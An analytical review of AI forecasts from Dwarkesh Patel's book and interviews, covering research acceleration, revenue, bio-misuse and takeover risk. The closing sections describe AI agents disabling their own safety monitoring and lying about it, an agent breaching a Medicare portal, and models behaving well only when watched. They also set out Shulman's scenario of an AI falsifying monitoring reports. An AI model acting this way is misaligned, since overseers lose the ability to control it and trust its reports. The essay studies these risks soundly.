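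The Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken told Patel that AI models would automate white-collar tasks within five years even if they stopped improving, once companies had collected enough data on each task. In response, Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences as well as a human editor would. This is one of the better resolution criteria anyone in his circle has offered. In February 2026 he put the same example to Amodei, who gave about even odds that it would happen in one to three years, several years earlier than Patel's forecast.

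Amodei mainly replied that learning on the job may not be necessary. A new programmer might need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context window and start work. Patel objected that programming is unusual because so much of what a newcomer must learn is already written down. Amodei answered that broad training together with a long context might be enough for the country of geniuses, and would certainly be enough for trillions of dollars in revenue. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

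Patel and Amodei disagree about how far longer contexts can go. Patel told Limitless Podcast that a window of a million or two million tokens holds at most an hour of conversation, while Amodei said that a million words would take him days or weeks to read. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 80 hours of speech, so Amodei is much closer. Patel's stronger point was about computation. The standard design compares every token with every other, so doubling the context quadruples the work, and going from a million tokens to a billion would multiply it by a million. Amodei calls long contexts an engineering problem, which may be true for ten million tokens but is harder to believe for a billion.

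Other writers questioned whether Patel's experience was typical. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the task is done. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to the essay that some extra training would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product. He thinks models can already learn from feedback in roughly the way people do, and that they differ only in degree, needing more examples and being worse at telling whether they did well, with both gaps shrinking.

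The objection that turned out to matter most came from a co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He argued that once AI could do most programming, research would speed up so much that an advance which seemed due in 2032 would arrive within the year. Patel's own forecasts show that he has since adopted a very similar view.

| Date | What Patel forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023, essay reprinted in the book | AGI | 70% by 2040 |
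| 2025, the book's closing summary | AGI | 60% by 2040 |
| June 2025 | AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish | 50% by 2028 |
| June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as a person does | 50% by 2032 |
| Early 2026, as he recalled it that November | Superintelligence | At least "the better part of a decade" |
| 13 November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |

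The book therefore contains two different probabilities for the same year. The target also changes in the later rows. Patel uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is more than most definitions of AGI require, so he now expects something harder sooner. This is hard to reconcile with the 2032 date, because an AI that matched the best people in every field would surely be able to learn a video editor's job.

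Patel's reasoning has changed as much as his dates. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* treated the industry's reliance on tasks with checkable answers as a bad sign, because anyone close to building a humanlike learner wouldn't need them. Eleven months later, success on such tasks was his main reason for expecting superintelligence, because he thinks they make up most of AI research. He has still not concluded that models can learn on the job. On 24 November 2026 he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but still couldn't be his video editor.

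Two more years of evidence have not led Patel's guests to agree either. Patel (2026), introducing *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. That gap is almost as wide as the range in the book.

### Growth, revenue and jobs

The publisher's description of Patel's book lists "explosive economic growth" among its subjects, and Carl Shulman made the case for it on the podcast in June 2023. Production needs both workers and machines, and because the number of workers grows slowly, each additional machine adds less output than the one before. If AI and robots could do the workers' jobs, the economy could produce workers as well as machines, and population would no longer limit growth. Doubling the machines and the artificial workers together would roughly double output, part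 of which would pay for more of both.

Tyler Cowen expects bottlenecks and forecasts far less growth. A host of Limitless Podcast summarised his estimate as an extra half a percentage point a year, against the 7 to 8% growth that Satya Nadella associates with AGI, and placed Patel nearer to Nadella. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that 10 to 20% was possible. Compounding widens these differences. An economy growing 2% a year would be 22% bigger after a decade, or 28% bigger with Cowen's extra half point. Nadella's rate would roughly double the economy, and Amodei's would multiply it by between 2.6 and 6.2.

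Amodei accepts much of Cowen's reasoning. He said that even if AI invents a cure, somebody must test it, manufacture it and get it approved, and that polio still survives decades after the vaccine. He thinks these delays will last a few years, while Cowen thinks they will absorb most of the gain.

Growth in 2026 can't show which estimates are right, because the high ones apply only once AI can replace workers generally, and an extra half a percentage point a year would be hard to tell from the economy's normal ups and downs. Neither the United States nor the world economy is growing at anything close to 10% a year, so explosive growth has not begun.

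Revenue is easier to check. *Will LLMs lead to an artificial general intelligence?* (Patel, 2025), an authorised excerpt from the book, reports that 5% of companies officially used language models and that the leading developer was on course to lose $5 billion in 2024. Amodei says that Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024, and $9 or 10 billion in 2025. When Patel discussed the book in July 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $10 billion, a tiny fraction of the $60 trillion he said the world pays in wages. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 but had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

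Amodei found it hard to imagine AI companies not earning trillions of dollars a year before 2030. OpenAI would have to grow about 2.6-fold every year to reach even $1 trillion a year by the end of 2029. It grew faster than that between mid-2025 and late 2026, so the forecast is not absurd, but several companies would have to sustain growth rates that no business of their size has managed.

Patel noticed that Anthropic was buying less computing power than the forecast would justify. Amodei explained that two more years of tenfold growth would bring annual revenue to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but that if he bought computing power on that scale and revenue reached only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. This is a sensible reason for caution and fits his 2023 warning about friction. It also means he is unwilling to risk the company on the exact year.

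Productivity is harder to measure, because people are poor judges of their own. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI tools but completed about 20% less work. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable. Neither the study nor Amodei's claim is good evidence about the whole economy, because the study covered older tools and Anthropic sells the newer ones.

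Amodei offers a useful scale for AI's effect on software jobs. AI may write 90% of the lines of code, then all of them, then do 90% of a programmer's tasks, then all of today's tasks. Only after that might demand for programmers fall by 90%. In early 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic and some other places, while jessicata marks it false "in the relevant sense" because the number of lines is not very informative. Their disagreement is only about the first step on the scale. Another forecast jessicata records, that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months, was far more extreme and proved wrong. Patel's own figure of less than a quarter can't be checked because it assumed that progress would stop.

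The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is the best direct measure of whether AI can do paid work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

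This large rise came without the continual learning that Patel thought so important, which counts in Amodei's favour. But a freelance project comes with a brief and ends on delivery, so the index doesn't measure the understanding built up over months that Patel says makes an employee valuable. It also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI could take, because a client whose agent fails on more than half of its projects must still check every one. Wiblin, reviewing the year's evidence on AGI timelines, counts the gap between tidy and messy tasks among the biggest open questions, and describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

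One forecast about messy work comes due this month. Sholto Douglas and Bricken told Patel in 2025 that by the end of 2026 a user could tell an AI "Go do my taxes", and it would search emails and orders, chase missing invoices, ask about unclear cases and file the return. Patel bet against it and thought there was an even chance of it happening by 2028. He will probably win, because the best agent still fails on most freelance projects.

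## Forecasts about AI-driven research, misuse and loss of control

Much of the thinking behind the Explosion chapter of *The Scaling Era* goes back to Carl Shulman. In June 2023, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he gave Patel the full argument that AI will come to do the research that improves AI, progress will accelerate, and systems with the wrong aims may then be able to take power. Patel said that many earlier guests had got their biggest ideas from Shulman.

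The source for each forecast below is an interview (for Aschenbrenner, also an essay), rather than a review or preview of the book.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Fallen due? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, April 2023 | Near-certain catastrophe if people build AI much smarter than themselves | No date given |
| Shulman, June 2023 | AI research speeds itself up; a $100 billion training run would "probably" be enough to start it | No date given |
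| Shulman, June 2023 | AI takes power by force: "one in four or one in five" | No date given |
| Amodei, August 2023 | AI could help with large biological attacks in two or three years; "could be 50-50" | Yes, in summer 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AGI by 2027 is plausible, then a decade of progress in algorithms within a year | No |

### Why research might speed itself up

Shulman starts with the history of computer chips. Over the period he cites, computing power per dollar rose about a million-fold, or about 20 doublings, while the research workforce behind that progress grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of the workforce therefore went with nearly five doublings of computing power per dollar.

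Shulman concludes from these numbers that progress would speed up if AI did the research, though people often read them as bad news because progress needs more and more researchers. Twice the computing power would run twice as many artificial researchers, but the next doubling would need only about 16% more of them, so it would come sooner.

He expects software to accelerate before hardware, because a better training method works at once on every chip a company owns, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. In 2023 he thought software improvements were doubling the effective value of a given amount of compute about every eight months, and that each doubling would take 25 to 35% more effort than the last.

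Suppose AI did all the work and each doubling also doubled the effective workforce. Successive doublings would then take 8 months, 5.2 months, 3.4 months and so on, each about 65% as long as the one before. The infinite series adds up to about 23 months, so improvement would be unlimited by then. That is impossible, and Shulman says progress would slow again as software approached the limits of the hardware, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

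Shulman thinks AI could start speeding up AI research before it matches people at everything. A tool that makes researchers 0.1% more productive hardly matters, but he thinks the feedback becomes important once AI adds 50 or 100%. Weak models could add that much through sheer quantity of work, for example by writing a billion programming problems and testing their own solutions. He was right that this kind of practice would become important, since reinforcement learning has grown. In his account, human-level AI is already "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion". The $100 billion training run he discusses is a long way off, since the most expensive so far cost hundreds of millions.

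### Star researchers and scarce experiments

Patel doubted that large numbers of researchers would help much. He thought a handful of people like Sutskever were responsible for most of the big advances, and pointed out that AI companies don't hire crowds of average workers to free up their best researchers. Shulman agreed that some researchers are worth more than ten average ones. He also gave an example of useless partial automation, a self-driving car with ten times the human accident rate, which would cost more in insurance than it saved in wages. But he said a lot of AI research is engineering and trial and error, and that handing the routine parts to AI gives good researchers more time for the rest.

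Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how the remaining human work limits the speedup from AI. If AI does a fraction p of the work k times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k) times faster. Doing 80% of the work ten times faster makes the whole job about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the whole job would be only five times faster.

Experiments are a harder constraint to avoid because they need chips as well as researchers. Patel asked about ideas that nobody can judge without a $10 million trial run. Shulman agreed that such runs would be expensive but expected AI to learn more from small models and small problems. This approach works only for ideas whose benefits appear at small scale.

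The shortage of compute also weakens Shulman's claim that added effort outweighs rising difficulty. He cites estimates that the effective compute gained from better software doubled in under a year, while the number of researchers took several years to double. This makes researchers look very productive. But spending on training was doubling about every six months in the same period, and Shulman acknowledges that more compute lets people run more experiments and find better algorithms, so some of the software gains came from having more chips. A sudden increase in AI researchers would achieve less without more chips, and running them would take up some of the existing ones.

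Amodei accepted the outline of the argument in August 2023, telling Patel that AI would first speed up human researchers, then equal them, then become the main contributor to scientific progress. But he suspected that the detailed models were right about one thing and "wrong about ten other things". He is almost certainly right, because any detailed model will get something wrong, but it would be more useful to know which errors would stop the acceleration.

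In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, and in an interview with Patel that month, Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that automated researchers could then fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He considered the shortage of compute a serious constraint, but thought AI researchers would waste less of it by choosing experiments better and making fewer mistakes. His date has not passed, but measurements from 2026 give some idea of how much progress is still needed.

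### How much AI sped up research in 2026

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that coding models were giving a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Patel asked why, if these tools were so valuable, the leading AI companies kept overtaking one another every few months. Amodei answered that 5% had been too small to matter and that the advantage was only now becoming noticeable. He expected it to snowball, but more gradually than in the process Shulman describes. His figure was still well below the 50% at which Shulman thinks the feedback becomes important.

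METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a much higher estimate in November. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

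If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI contributed a speed-up of about 80%, well inside Shulman's range. But Lorica reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. If AI's share is 80% in each case, its contribution would be 8% at a pace of 1.1 and 152% at 2.9. At 1.4 it would be 32%, which fits Amodei's snowball better than Shulman's explosion.

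Outsiders can't narrow this range much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. Even people who saw the evidence found several plausible ways to interpret it.

METR has a record of disagreeing with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

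The amount of code is a poor substitute for such measurements. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that code hasn't become wordier. If AI uses three lines where a person would have used one, the eightfold increase shrinks to less than threefold.

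Revenue, which pays for more chips, can also be misleading. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in the total could speed up just because Anthropic's share was rising.

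Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that recent gains were due in large part to AI helping to build its successors.

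Both statements could be true. If research keeps getting harder, AI may supply the extra effort needed to keep progress steady, which would make AI important without making progress faster. The October report is still the better evidence, because it is based on measurements and Kavukcuoglu has a product to promote.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models can come up with a new idea by asking two of them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote up their results too favourably. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method.

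This supports Patel's old objection about star researchers. It also counts against his more recent view that success on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to AI research, because the models did badly even though the value of a training method is easy to measure.

AI is clearly helping with AI research, but even METR's central estimate is far below Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up. A single doubling of the pace doesn't show that each gain will speed up the next. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so the end of 2027 should provide a much better test.

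### Amodei's warning about biological attacks

Misuse of AI requires neither an intelligence explosion nor an AI with harmful aims of its own. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that models might enable large-scale biological attacks in two to three years. The following week he told Patel that Anthropic had spent about six months studying the whole process of such an attack with leading specialists. He was worried about practical knowledge that textbooks leave out, rather than information anyone can find with a search engine. Models could occasionally supply that knowledge, though they still made things up. He based his forecast on the improvement between older and newer models.

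Patel reminded Amodei that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse, which later looked laughable. He replied that the people involved had been uncertain and had wanted to establish a habit of caution. Amodei was uncertain this time too, and said the odds "could be 50-50".

He forecast what models would be able to do, not whether anyone would carry out an attack. His forecast could therefore be right even though no large-scale biological attack in which AI played a decisive part is publicly known. Attackers also need materials, skill and a motive, and the companies' safeguards may have stopped some people from getting help.

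Developers became more worried at about the time he expected. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to people with basic technical training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several companies adding safeguards for this reason. The companies said they could not rule out the danger, which is a much weaker claim than having demonstrated it.

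A more reassuring laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet. The AI group was no more likely to complete the full set of core tasks, although it did somewhat better on most of the individual ones. The trial used models from the beginning of Amodei's two-to-three-year window, and models at the end of that window were considerably stronger. On this evidence, his warning was reasonable, but the evidence doesn't show that it came true.

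### How faster research could lead to a takeover

Shulman thinks an AI takeover would probably begin on the servers where AI runs. The tools for training, testing and monitoring a model are software, so a misaligned system that broke into those servers could falsify the results and keep sending its owners good reports. The owners would go on building the data centres, robots and weapons that the system would later control.

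In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Patel asked Shulman how likely a forcible takeover was. Shulman said "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10%, because he had then hoped for several more decades to prepare.

The argument depends on trained systems wanting power, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Shulman says this could happen because training rewards behaviour and can't directly reward motives. A model that is always honest may score the same as one that is honest only when people could catch it lying. The second may even score higher, because people sometimes reward a false answer that they believe.

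Amodei was concerned about loss of control because he expected models to become very powerful and thought developers were bad at controlling them. He was not fully convinced by the general argument that powerful systems converge on dangerous goals, and he did not think the concern depended on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than either of them. Shulman described Yudkowsky's view as almost certain doom. Patel raised one of Yudkowsky's objections with Shulman, that researchers can barely work out what a few artificial neurons do, so they can hardly tell whether a huge model has learned to be honest or only to avoid getting caught.

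Shulman replied that an AI conspiracy would be harder to keep secret than any human one. Developers can construct situations that tempt a model to misbehave, examine its internal workings for signs of lying, and reward it for exposing its own plans. Even if early systems had bad motives, people might get enough useful safety research out of them to fix the problem.

Patel objected that a man who gets an electric shock whenever a lie detector catches him may become a better liar. Amodei thinks developers should use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to inspect a model but never train the model to pass the inspection. This partly addresses Patel's objection, but not Shulman's other concern that people might have only months to do all this during an intelligence explosion.

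### What can be tested about alignment now

Amodei told Patel in 2023 that alignment and values were "not guaranteed to emerge with scale". Predicting text teaches a model facts about the world but leaves open what it should value. He thought models were neither safe nor doomed by default, and that the outcome would depend on many details of their training.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training, and taught each one that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader would reward.

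More training of this kind made the model's aims worse, which supports Amodei's claim and the first part of Shulman's account of how bad motives arise. But the study covers only one training run, and preferring to please a grader is very different from planning to seize power.

Legg proposed having the AI reason explicitly about ethics. He told Patel in October 2023 that models answered without deliberating, and that correcting their answers one at a time was like training oneself out of a bad habit. He wanted a system to list its options, predict the consequences of each, judge them by ethical principles and choose the best, while people checked its reasoning. Patel objected that a model trained on Mao's writings would understand Maoist ethics too, and asked how anyone could make sure it followed the right principles. Legg said developers would have to specify the principles and keep checking.

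Reasoning models now do the step-by-step part, but checking has become harder. In a November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, investigators examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart. The models often detect that a situation looks fake or that a task is a trap. A model that can detect when people are testing its ethics can give good answers without being trustworthy the rest of the time. Patel kept raising this problem, and Legg's proposal doesn't solve it.

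Behaviour outside tests is therefore especially valuable evidence. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* describes two more recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

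These cases matter because Shulman's takeover scenario begins with the loss of this kind of control. But OpenAI discovered what had happened, and there is no evidence that the agents were pursuing a long-term plan. The timing fits Amodei's 2023 forecast that misuse would become dangerous first, and that models probably wouldn't be independent enough to cause serious alignment problems within two years but might be soon afterwards.

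Shulman's hope that AI could help with alignment also has some support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In 2023 Shulman estimated that only a few hundred people worked on preventing an AI catastrophe, so even ordinary research could help a lot if there were enough of it.

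However, the agents had a score to improve, and nobody has a comparable score for whether a model would stay honest once it could stop being honest without risk to itself. Yudkowsky's forecast is about systems in that position. Good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence against his forecast, because people who share his fears expect weaker systems to seem aligned.
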